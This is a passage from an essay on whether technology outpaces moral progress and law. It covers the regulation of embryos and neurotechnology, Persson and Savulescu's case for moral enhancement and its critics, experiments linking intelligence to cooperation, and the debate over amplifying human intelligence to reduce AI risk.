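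Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio object instead that theorists choose the mismatch to suit their politics. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that the demand for a just distribution of wealth was a leftover from life in hunting bands and a danger to market societies. Persson and Savulescu start from the same small groups and worry that people care too little about global inequality. In both cases the theorists had already decided which motives were bad, and the evolutionary story added only the suggestion that those motives would be hard to change. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio also note that dispositions develop inside a society's norms and institutions, so it is misleading to treat psychology as slow and institutions as a separate, fast process. Researchers still disagree about how much ancient groups fought, and an evolutionary history of morals also has to explain why people are curious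 about strangers and care for them.

These objections defeat the claim that evolution has set a known ceiling on moral progress, but they don't show that bad motives are easy to change. In experiments, people split into groups at random still favour their own group, wherever that tendency comes from. Even if moral psychology is almost fixed, it was also almost fixed over the last thousand years, when societies gave up judicial torture, hereditary serfdom and legal slavery. Whatever produced those changes was faster than genetic evolution, so the speed that matters for step 2 is how fast values and institutions change.

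### Shared values

The average opinion in a society can shift in two ways. People can change their minds, or young people with different opinions can replace old people who die, which sociologists call cohort replacement. Roughly,

yearly change = average change of mind + share of adults replaced × (newcomers' average − leavers' average).

Public opinion changes slowly if the only cause is younger generations replacing older ones. If adult life lasts 60 years, about one adult in 60 is replaced each year. If 70% of new adults support something that 30% of those dying supported, support rises by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year (40 ÷ 60), and a shift of 30 points takes 45 years.

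The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) studied how often people change their minds, using the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Someone who gives a different answer in the second interview may have changed their mind or answered carelessly. The third interview helps to distinguish these. If people form new opinions and keep them, their third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If they have settled opinions but answer a little erratically, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Most of the 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that Kiley and Vaisey examined fitted the settled pattern better. The clearest exceptions concerned public behaviour and prominent issues such as gay rights.

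This implies that cohort replacement accounts for most of the change on most questions, at least in the United States. The share varies widely between questions, though, so no single percentage applies to all values, and four years is too short to detect very slow changes of mind. The share was lower for same-sex marriage. In the same survey, American support for it rose from 11% in 1988 to 68% in 2018. That is almost two points a year, much faster than replacement alone could produce. The sociologist Dawn Baunach split the trend up to 2010 into its two parts and found that most of it came from people changing their minds.

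Values can change within a few decades, and occasionally within a single decade. That is about as fast as embryo selection could affect public life, or as brain implants have moved from first trial to ordinary medicine, but much too slow to keep up with the sudden lead that whole brain emulation might give. Enhancement could also slow changes in values. Hughes expects augmentation to lengthen healthy life, and if adult life lasted 120 years instead of 60, cohort replacement would run at half the speed. Changing values would then depend much more on persuasion.

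People don't always need new values to judge a new technology. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 69% of American adults said they were worried about brain chips that would improve the thinking of healthy people. Whether or not the worry is justified, people had it well before such chips were available.

### Why law is late

The sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). It is the time between a change in material culture, such as machines and buildings, and the adjustment of "adaptive" culture, the customs and institutions that regulate how material culture is used. Ogburn's best-known example is the industrial accident. After about 1870, powered machinery injured more and more American workers, who had to sue their employers and prove negligence to get any money. Most states did not introduce automatic compensation until the 1910s, a lag of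 some forty years.

The example also shows that technology doesn't determine how long the lag lasts. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, and Britain passed a compensation act in 1897. The machines were much the same in all three countries, and the difference in timing came from politics and courts. A long lag is therefore evidence about particular institutions, and doesn't show that long lags are inevitable.

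In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which makes good timing difficult even for a government that wants to act. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their work, cities and investments around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, when cars were new, a British royal commission worried most about the dust they raised from unsealed roads. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be mistakes, rather than relying on better forecasts. His advice is relevant to merging because people can cancel a software subscription much more easily than they can have an implant removed, and they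 cannot remove an edited gene from their descendants.

Legal scholars call the law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant and colleagues, who made the term widely known in a 2011 book, argued that statutes stay fixed while technology changes, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. The first problem is easy to overstate, because a lot of law is written in general terms. Rules on assault, fraud and negligence already covered brain implants when people first received them. American law has also required permission to test risky medical devices on people since 1976, forty years before Neuralink was founded. New technology causes legal trouble mainly where existing rules don't cover it, or where their wording covers it by accident.

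### IVF and edited embryos

Reproductive medicine is a useful test because it has already produced a technology that changes who is born. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and a new licensing authority began work the following year. Doctors had therefore created embryos for twelve years without a statute governing the practice, though a voluntary body licensed the work in the second half of that period.

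The Act took twelve years to arrive, but it also regulated things that nobody could yet do. It banned keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, a limit researchers did not come close to until 2016. It also barred clinics from altering the genes of an embryo's cells during treatment, 22 years before scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR and 28 years before the first edited babies. When researchers later found a way to prevent some inherited diseases by replacing an embryo's mitochondria, the small structures that supply cells with energy, Parliament debated the matter and made a specific exception in 2015.

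The edited babies were born in China, where the rules were weaker. Government guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui announced the birth of the twins in November 2018. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and from March 2021 Chinese criminal law explicitly covered the implantation of edited or cloned embryos, with up to seven years in prison. The response took 27 months. It was quick partly because almost no one defended the experiment, and no industry or large group of patients stood to lose from stricter rules.

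Embryo selection is harder to control because it already has customers. British clinics may test embryos only for approved medical purposes, so they cannot choose one for its predicted intelligence. The United States has no comparable statute, and companies there sell such predictions openly. Britain had its rule in good time, but in December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that some patients were getting round it. They used data protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data, then sent it to an American company to have the embryos ranked.

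### Neurotechnology

Governments have begun to regulate devices that read or alter brain activity, but most of the new laws concern data. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) describes the first four U.S. state laws, and Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) covers the two that Vermont passed this year.

| Measure | Status | Brain data | Enhancement |
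|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, constitutional amendment | In force since October 2021 | Requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and information from it | No specific rule; leaves the conditions for using technology on people to ordinary law |
| Colorado | In force since August 2024 | Sensitive data, if used for identification | None |
| California | In force since January 2025 | Sensitive data; consumers can have it deleted and refuse its sale | None |
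| Montana | In force since October 2025 | Similar protection to genetic data | Defines "mental augmentation", but only to decide which data the law covers |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted November 2025; not binding | Consent and strict safeguards | Asks states to ban some uses and write guidance on others |
| Connecticut | In force since July 2026 | Sensitive data; needs consent | None |
| Vermont, S.71 | Takes effect January 2028 | Needs consent and a use reasonably necessary to the original purpose | None |
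| Vermont, H.814 | Enacted 2026 | Recognises a right to privacy, without enforcement | Recognises a right to protection from neurotechnological interventions, without enforcement |
| Delaware | Takes effect January 2027 | Needs opt-in consent | None |

Chile amended its constitution early to say that scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. In 2023 its Supreme Court used the amendment to order Emotiv, an American maker of brain-scanning headsets, to delete a former senator's brain recordings. But the amendment did not give Chile a working system of regulation. The country's general data protection law was due to take effect in December 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Chile's data protection law faces delay to October 15, 2027*, reports that senators backed a further postponement while all five seats on the new regulator's board were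 empty.

Vermont came closest to regulating what a device may do to a mind. As introduced, H.814 would have forbidden electronic devices to bypass a person's conscious decisions without consent, and Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that the bill called this "conscious bypass". Legislators removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving a list of rights that nobody can enforce and an instruction to an advisory council to report by January 2027. The state's data law, S.71, is stronger. A customer who lets a meditation app collect brain data has not thereby allowed the company to use it for advertising. Delaware followed in September, and Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) describes a similar consent rule.

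The UNESCO Recommendation is the only text in the table that covers enhancement in much detail, and it has no legal force. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it asks governments to prohibit any pressure on people to enhance themselves and any enhancement that undermines dignity, identity or equal opportunity, and to decide which other uses are acceptable, off limits or in need of strict conditions. A guide to the text from three of UNESCO's national commissions adds that healthy children should not receive neurotechnology to improve their performance, and that laws on enhancement should not make social inequality worse. These are the right subjects for step 2, but governments still have to make all the difficult decisions, such as which enhancements undermine equal opportunity when private schools and tutors arguably do so already.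 According to Smedley (2025), the text also took six years' work, in a field where investment had grown by 700% between 2014 and 2021.

Legislators have understandably concentrated on data, because they usually respond to products that exist. Companies already sell headbands that record brain activity, but nobody sells an implant that makes healthy people cleverer. Amending a privacy law is also easy. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) observes that most of the state laws add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data, and argues that this is not enough to protect the privacy of the mind. In *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, September 2026), the European Commission's ethics advisers say that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could adapt to a person and shape that person's thinking through continuous feedback, and that governments therefore need to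 oversee the whole infrastructure and not only the data.

All these proposals protect the person wearing the device from the company behind it. Step 2 of the argument about a widening gap is also about whether the law can protect everyone else from the effects of that person's advantage. Rafael Yuste, the neuroscientist who helped start the neurorights campaign, and his colleagues originally asked for five rights, including fair access to mental augmentation. American states have passed laws on mental privacy but not on fair access.

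### The case for faster moral progress

Buchanan and Powell think pessimists underrate institutions. Their main evidence is what they call the inclusivist anomaly. If evolution had made people unchangeably loyal to their own group, the abolition of slavery and the spread of human rights should not have happened. They explain these changes by treating moral psychology as adaptable. Where people face war, scarcity or disease, hostility to outsiders tends to be useful and develop strongly. Where life is safe and trade is possible, cooperation with outsiders is beneficial, and people come to sympathize with more of them. Institutions that provide safety can therefore improve people's morals without changing their genes, and the new morals help to support better institutions.

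Fabiano accepts that morals are flexible but doubts that this is enough. Abolition met extreme resistance, and in the United States it took a civil war. Even in Britain, the act that freed most slaves in the empire came 46 years after the main campaign against the slave trade was founded in 1787. Fabiano argues that nobody can be sure such methods will work in time against new technological dangers, and wants research on biomedical moral enhancement to continue as well.

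Abolition is a hard case, though, because slavery was thousands of years old and made many powerful people rich. It shows how long reform takes at the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma. Rules made at the early stage meet much less resistance. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon two years before anyone landed there. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made them standard equipment. Britain's rules on embryos were also made early. In each case lawmakers could describe the forbidden act precisely, and few people yet depended on it.

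Cognitive enhancement meets the second condition today but mostly fails the first. A ban on weapons in orbit covers an act that nearly everyone recognises as a threat, whereas better memory is good for the person who has it and often for others, and any harm would come from many people's separate choices. Lawmakers could still set narrow rules early, such as a ban on employers requiring implants, but it is much harder to write a rule in advance that stops an advantage from becoming too large.

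If wide sympathies depend on safety, as Buchanan and Powell argue, they can shrink when people feel threatened, and that matters more here than the speed of past reforms. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio object to calling inclusive societies an anomaly, since the word implies that exclusion is the normal human condition, but they agree that any social order can be unstable. A contest between enhanced and unenhanced people, or between countries trying to enhance their citizens first, could create the kind of fear that makes morals worse, in which case technology would push moral development backwards as well as outpace it.

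### Responsibility and power on one scale

The claim that morality lags behind technology also has a religious history. Romano Guardini, a Catholic priest and philosopher, argued in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that modern people had gained enormous power without learning to use it well. Pope Francis took up this argument in his encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), which says that technological development "has not been accompanied by a development in human responsibility, values and conscience". The encyclical points to nuclear weapons and to the technology that totalitarian governments used to kill millions. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV extended the concern to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person.

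Guardini's claim is persuasive as a description of the twentieth century, but it is difficult to test because responsibility has no agreed unit. Since 1950 many countries have ended legal racial segregation and given women equal rights in law, but farming has also become far more intensive, and people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat. Someone who measures moral development by legal equality will see rapid progress, while someone who measures it by animal suffering may see the worst period in history. Technology has no single scale either, since the cursor speed of an implant, the effect of a pill and the accuracy of a genetic score can't be added together. A graph that shows technology rising faster than morality can therefore illustrate the worry, but it isn't evidence for it.

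Step 2 does not need such a graph if it compares two dates for each technology: when people first used it in a way that could seriously harm others, and when an adequate rule came into force. Deciding whether a rule is adequate still requires a moral judgement, but a much smaller one than ranking whole civilisations. By this test, Britain was 28 years early in regulating edited embryos, and the United States was decades late in regulating factory accidents. Nobody has yet used implants that enhance healthy people in a way that could seriously harm others, so a rule for them is not yet late.

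The test also distinguishes slow enhancement from fast. If the effects take twenty years to appear, a legislature that needs twelve years can still act in time. But no legislature can respond in an afternoon, so only existing rules would apply to a sudden improvement in implants people already have. American regulators require approval for significant changes to the software of high-risk implants, which could delay such an update. However, they would check whether it was safe and effective for the patient, and an update could easily pass that check while giving its users a large advantage over everyone else.

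## Why greater ability without better morals could be dangerous

Slow rules matter only if people would do serious harm with abilities that the rules fail to cover. Step 3 of the argument claims that the risk of a catastrophe for everyone rises when ability grows and morals stay the same. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for this. Neither is hostile to enhancement. Their warning against making people cleverer surprised critics because Savulescu had earlier argued that there is a moral obligation to provide enhancements that greatly improve people's lives.

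### Persson and Savulescu's five points

They first made the argument in 2008, in five points:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly allows small groups and even individuals to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. In a population as large as the Earth's, a few people will want to do this, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
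4. Moral enhancement on the necessary scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement adds to this badness, until people find effective means of moral enhancement and use them.

The words "in one respect" make the conclusion quite weak. Cars are worse than walking in one respect, because they kill people, but most people still want cars. Persson and Savulescu wrote that they had not tried to settle whether the good sides of science outweigh the bad. But elsewhere in the same paper they called the added risk unacceptable unless moral enhancement reached everyone, so their critics had some excuse for reading them as opponents of cognitive enhancement.

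Persson and Savulescu (2011) went further in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, suggesting that technological development became worse, all things considered, about half a century earlier, when it gave people the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and that it will stay so until people can handle those means responsibly. Ultimate Harm is their term for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They blame the mismatch between modern weapons and a moral psychology that evolved in small groups.

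Ultimate Harm is far worse than the harm to millions in point 2. A plague that killed a billion people would not count, because the survivors could rebuild and learn from it. Even an all-out nuclear war, which could starve billions, would probably leave survivors. Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain, this century, the power to destroy life on Earth through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Their examples support the fear of mass killing much better than they support this forecast.

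### A simple model of the risk

Suppose that N people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability p. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million and 1,000 people have the ability, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. If a million people have it, the risk is about 63%, even though nobody has become more wicked. This illustrates points 2 and 3.

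If defences stop 99% of attempts, the risk with a million capable people falls from 63% to about 1% a year, which still adds up to 63% over a century. To get back to 0.1% a year, defences would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. In general, if a thousand times as many people have the ability, the risk stays the same only if defences stop all but a thousandth of the attempts.

The formula assumes that everybody has the same p, that p never changes and that people act independently. Dropping the first assumption makes little difference, because when the individual probabilities are small, the risk depends almost entirely on their sum. A thousand people with a p of one in a thousand are about as dangerous as a million people with a p of one in a million, so it matters a lot who seeks out the ability.

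The assumption that attempts are independent is less realistic, because members of a cult act together and attackers copy one another. Attempts would then cluster, so years with at least one attempt would be rarer than the formula implies, but those years would have more attempts. The value of p would also change over time. A near miss would probably lead governments to tighten security, while a war could make more people desperate. The figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows p or N.

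N is very small today for an attack that could threaten all of humanity. Nielsen (2024), a scientist who used to work on AI, asks in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* whether it will stay small. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. No one knows of such a recipe, but Nielsen thinks someone will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions. The evidence is mostly historical. Before physicists understood chain reactions, it would have seemed absurd that bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city. Nielsen admits that the forecast rests on an intuition that economists, for instance, tend not to share.

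Enhancement could raise N directly by making more people clever enough to use existing methods. If everyone used embryo selection, N might rise by a factor of about 3.5 for a weapon that only people with an IQ above 145 could build. A recipe that anyone could follow would raise N by a factor of thousands without any enhancement. An AI system that supplied the missing expertise would do the same, and Nielsen expects superhuman AI to bring such recipes sooner. Moderate enhancement is therefore probably a minor source of this danger. Radical enhancement is more worrying because it could speed up science.

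### Is it easier to harm than to help?

To support point 1, Persson and Savulescu cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which a student killed 32 people within minutes. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives that quickly. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris called this "manifestly absurd". He cited a man's attempt to set off a bomb on Flight 253 as it approached Detroit in December 2009. A passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on the man and probably saved all 290 people on board, nine times as many as died at Virginia Tech. Harris also cited smallpox, which killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. A permanent remedy keeps saving lives every year, so it may eventually save more people than the disease killed.

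Persson and Savulescu answer that chances to kill many people are more common than chances to save many. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save a planeload of people, and Schuringa got it only because somebody else had put them in danger. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country, whereas English colonists had spread the disease with infected blankets, without any medical knowledge. Defenders also have to block every means of attack, while an attacker needs only one. Even if everyone were immune to smallpox, an attacker could still use Ebola or nuclear bombs.

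This is a good reply, but Persson and Savulescu add a bad argument to it. They compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly all the cards stay in place. They argue that killing someone takes away the person's whole future, while saving someone supplies only one of the countless conditions for that future, so the rescuer deserves credit for only part of it. Yet they define a benefit as leaving someone better off than they would have been without the action. By that definition, a doctor who saves a 40-year-old who then lives to 80 provides forty years of life, the same amount a murderer would have taken away. Killing one person therefore does as much harm as saving one does good, although the chances to do each are not equally common.

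Harm to the whole world may be impossible to undo. Harris argues that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu reply that this rescue doesn't protect the world from the next madman, or from an asteroid. Rescuers have to succeed every time because one failure is enough to destroy the world, so a risk of 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. Harris's argument is much stronger for disasters that people can recover from, because they can improve their defences after each one, as they eventually did with smallpox.

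### Cognitive enhancement as a defence

Harris's more important objection is that cleverer people would also be better at preventing disasters. They might design a vaccine against an engineered virus in time, find ways to limit climate change or learn to deflect asteroids. Delay also does harm, since people die every day from causes that faster science might have removed. Harris adds that people can cause disasters without malice, and quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that "in a global village there will be global village idiots". Making people kinder would not stop a well-meaning technician from releasing a virus by accident.

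Suppose in the model that a million people have dangerous abilities and that p is still one in a million, but that half of it comes from malice and half from mistakes. Perfect moral enhancement of all million people would reduce the yearly risk from 63% to 39%. Defences that stopped 99% of both attacks and accidents would reduce it much further, to 1%, though these numbers are invented.

The danger then depends on whether such good defences are possible. Nielsen warns that some recipes for ruin may be "dominant", meaning that they remain extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people invent. Persson and Savulescu gave Ebola as an example of a weapon without a practical defence. In 2011, the only vaccine was experimental and had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. The example is now out of date, because regulators approved a vaccine in 2019 that protects people in advance.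 Harris could fairly count this as a success for science, but the approval came after an epidemic in West Africa that killed more than 11,000 people, and an attacker could have used the virus before then.

Persson and Savulescu accept that mistakes are dangerous. They claim only that moral enhancement is necessary for safety, which leaves room for other measures. They also deny wanting to delay cognitive enhancement, and ask why people can't have both, because they think the search for drugs or genetic changes that improve morals is too urgent to hold back anything that might speed it up. This reply narrows their practical disagreement with Harris to how much research should go into moral enhancement, which he expects never to work as well as their argument requires.

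It does not justify their stronger claim that technological development is now bad all things considered. The global campaign against smallpox started in 1967, when the superpowers already had huge nuclear arsenals. Counting progress since then as a net loss means giving a fairly small risk of Ultimate Harm more weight than a very large number of lives already saved. That may be right, because Ultimate Harm would also prevent all future lives. But their claim then depends on that weighting, and examples of killers and rescuers do little to support it.

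In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the philosopher Elizabeth Fenton questions how Persson and Savulescu weigh the benefits of scientific progress. They had compared further progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter, because science could add only a little to "our already high quality of life". Fenton replies that this is false for the many people who live with disease, disability or failing crops. Fenton also argues that refusing to enhance people is risky. If only cleverer scientists, economists and politicians could deal with climate change in time, caution about enhancement might ruin humanity. Fenton is right to count the risk of doing nothing, but goes too far in saying that people will almost certainly not find a solution without enhancement, since cheap solar power and batteries came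 from unenhanced researchers.

Fenton also noticed that the argument is circular. Biomedical moral enhancement needs much more science, but faster science is what Persson and Savulescu fear, so people seem to be in danger whether they continue or stop. A later article, *The current debate*, mostly sides with Persson and Savulescu but finds that they never answered this criticism. In their reply to Harris, they in effect concede Fenton's point by agreeing that cognitive enhancement may be needed to find moral enhancement in time.

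In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose breaking the circle by controlling who gets cognitive enhancement first. Regulators would initially allow new forms of it only for scientists trying to develop moral enhancement. Once moral enhancement worked safely, other people could have cognitive enhancement too, if they accepted moral enhancement first. In the model, this plan keeps N small until p has fallen.

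Although the plan limits who is enhanced, it can't limit who uses the results. Most of the danger in point 2 comes from knowledge, which unenhanced people can get from published papers. Research on changing people's motives is also risky, because a drug that makes people more trusting would be useful to a dictator. And the scientists who went first would be deciding what counts as a moral improvement before their own morals had been improved, which is the difficulty Russell saw in 1924 with his benevolent physiologists.

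### Can people become cleverer without becoming better?

*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, by Carter and Gordon, argues that the aims of cognitive and moral enhancement cannot be neatly separated. This challenges an assumption behind the whole dispute, that ability and morals can change separately. Carter and Gordon hold that an enhancement is cognitive if it aims at a flourishing mind, which needs more than facts. One of their examples is Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer hold a conversation or make everyday decisions. His mind is not flourishing, because he lacks wisdom about how to live. Most philosophers who write about wisdom hold that a wicked person cannot be wise. If they are right, anyone who aims at real cognitive enhancement is partly aiming at moral improvement.

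Carter and Gordon also argue that moral enhancement would have to improve some kinds of thinking. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, which involve emotions such as gratitude, anger and guilt. The argument relies on the widely held view that emotions consist at least partly of judgements. To be angry with someone is to judge that they have done wrong, so people who judge badly will be angry with the wrong people.

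The second argument is more useful than the first. A person does need good judgement to act well, and strong sympathy combined with false beliefs can do a lot of damage. But the first argument is about what "cognitive enhancement" should mean. If a drug improved a poisoner's memory and nothing else, Carter and Gordon could say that it fell short of true cognitive enhancement, but the poisoner would still be more dangerous. The methods that exist or are under development are meant to produce modest gains, such as better attention or an embryo with a higher predicted IQ, and none is meant to increase wisdom.

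Harris makes a more practical case for the link. Racial prejudice usually includes false beliefs about other groups, which reasoning and education can correct. Harris credits education, public disapproval and law with a dramatic fall in racism over the past hundred years. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but doubt that it removes hostility to strangers, which they think can return when resources run short. They mention the 1990s massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. They also note that people often fail to do what they know is right, and more intelligence would not obviously strengthen a weak will.

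Carter and Gordon end with a proposal that does not depend on their definitions. They suggest that regulators could ask what an enhancement does rather than whether it is cognitive or moral. Regulators could ask whether it will lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it makes destructive technology easier to create or use. For a particular threat, they could ask which traits contribute most and how risky it would be to change them. Better impulse control, for example, might prevent many violent crimes but also help a patient terrorist. These questions are better than asking which category an enhancement belongs to, and some of them can be answered by testing.

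### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, the economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) studied whether people who do well on intelligence tests cooperate more. They recruited 792 participants at the University of Warwick for several versions of an experiment. In the main version, they grouped students by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them, and had them return two days after the test to play a game within their own group.

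The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 50, while the partner got 12. If both cheated, each earned 25. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average, and then everyone got a new partner. Cheating a cooperative partner therefore earned a player 2 extra points in that round, but the player could earn 23 fewer points in each later round if the partner retaliated.

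The two groups cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation later rose to 80–90% among the higher scorers and stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. The lower scorers were more likely to cheat right after both players had cooperated, and this small difference grew as partners responded to it. In games where cheating on an agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups did about equally well once players had reached an agreement.

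The higher scorers do not seem to have been nicer. When Proto and colleagues asked participants whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good, higher and lower scorers gave similar answers. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Intelligence helped people see and stick to what was in their long-term interest, and they stopped cooperating when cooperation no longer served that interest.

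Proto and colleagues also grouped people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. In the first round, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than the less agreeable ones, but most of the gap disappeared as players gained experience. If the same is true outside the laboratory, kinder motives alone may not keep people cooperating, and Persson and Savulescu's remedy would be less effective than they hope.

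These findings are most relevant to dangers that come from rivals who deal with each other repeatedly, such as arms races and disputes over emissions. More intelligent negotiators might well manage those better. The findings barely apply to a lone attacker who wants to destroy the world, because an attacker who succeeds never faces a partner's retaliation. Cognitive enhancement could therefore make war between states less likely while making terrorism more dangerous. The evidence is also limited because the participants were students playing for about £20, and the experiment compared people who already differed in intelligence rather than testing the effect of raising it.

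In a world with partial enhancement, people of very different abilities would have to cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) tested something similar in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They placed some of their 214 participants in Heidelberg in mixed groups and separated others by intelligence-test score. The mixed groups cooperated more and earned more overall. Lower scorers gained from mixing because they learned to cooperate from the higher scorers. The higher scorers earned somewhat less than they did among themselves and became harsher, more often refusing to cooperate again after a partner had cheated.

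Those players did not know each other's scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they did know, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability. In another game, where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Enhanced people who could recognise the unenhanced might behave the same way, even if they were no more selfish than anyone else.

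### The dispute over intelligence amplification

Recently the argument has turned to the risk that people will create an AI that escapes human control and kills everyone. Some people who fear this hope to raise human intelligence by 30 or 50 IQ points, most likely through embryo selection or editing, so that smarter people can work out how to make AI safe. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on such methods, argued for them in a 2025 essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* ("HIA" stands for "human intelligence amplification" and "X-risk" for "existential risk").

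The essay begins with the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to challenge people who oppose changing some human trait. Benson-Tilsen thinks the risk of catastrophe would not fall if everyone became less intelligent. It would also be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one for avoiding catastrophe, so raising intelligence would probably lower the risk.

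The first answer is less obvious than it looks, because a slightly less intelligent humanity might have taken another century to invent nuclear weapons and might have needed fewer defences. The test also compares levels of intelligence, while step 3 is about speed. Even if a cleverer world would be safer once everybody had adjusted, the transition could be dangerous, because laws, police and customs have adapted to the abilities people have now. Benson-Tilsen also raised this second problem in a 2026 follow-up that collected arguments for the opposite view.

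The 2025 essay also draws the opposite conclusion from Persson and Savulescu's first point. Performing surgery takes far more knowledge than cutting a patient open, and getting useful power from a pile of nuclear fuel is harder than making it melt down. Because good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones, extra intelligence should help people do good more than it helps them do harm. Some problems also allow only one attempt, so people need foresight to solve them instead of trial and error.

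This works for harms that are already easy to cause, but less well for mass killing, which has so far been difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill nearly everyone on Earth. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. If a lack of skill holds such groups back, greater intelligence would help them as well as the people trying to stop them.

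In the follow-up, Benson-Tilsen suggests that extra intelligence might speed up AI development more than it speeds up efforts to control AI. Research that makes AI more powerful attracts clever people with money and puzzles, and one idea quickly leads to others. Regulation depends more on persuading voters and officials, which takes time however clever the campaigners are. Benson-Tilsen also imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has the strength of an adult. The child might do little harm if it also had an adult's self-control, but otherwise the result would be a disaster.

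One commenter said the strongest argument against amplification is that it would produce people who are more capable but no wiser. Another pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on preventing a catastrophe from AI, which suggests that intelligence has little to do with good strategic judgement. This is weak evidence, because many of those people may have considered the danger and disagreed about it, or never had the chance to work on it. Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgement requires both high intelligence and other rare traits, so people with those traits would still achieve more if they were cleverer.

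Timing may matter more than any of this. Unless AI development slows greatly, children born through these methods will grow up too late to cause or prevent the catastrophe, and no faster method comes close to adding 30 points.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* answers the worry about wisdom by arguing that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so more intelligence should improve them. It probably does to some extent. But developers improve what they can measure, and an IQ test takes an hour or two, while no one has a comparable test of wisdom. A company can already rank embryos by predicted intelligence, but it has no score for predicting which child would use that intelligence well.

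## How enhanced people could pull ahead of everyone else

A company that ranks embryos by predicted intelligence can sell the service only to parents who want it and can pay, so some children will get an advantage that others don't. Most advantages of this kind fade as other people catch up. According to step 4 of the argument, people who enhance early will instead keep getting further ahead. Bernal expected this if the lead was hard to copy and the leaders kept improving themselves.

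### What makes a lead grow

A head start does not usually grow by itself. Suppose two groups improve their abilities in the same way, but one begins ten years earlier. Let A stand for a group's ability, with

yearly growth of A = k × A^p,

where k is a constant and p measures how much existing ability helps with the next improvement. If p is 1, ability grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 5% a year, the early group is about 1.63 times as able as the late one when the late one starts, and it stays that far ahead. If p is below 1, improvements get harder to find and the late group gradually closes the gap in proportion. The early group pulls further ahead in proportion only if p is above 1.

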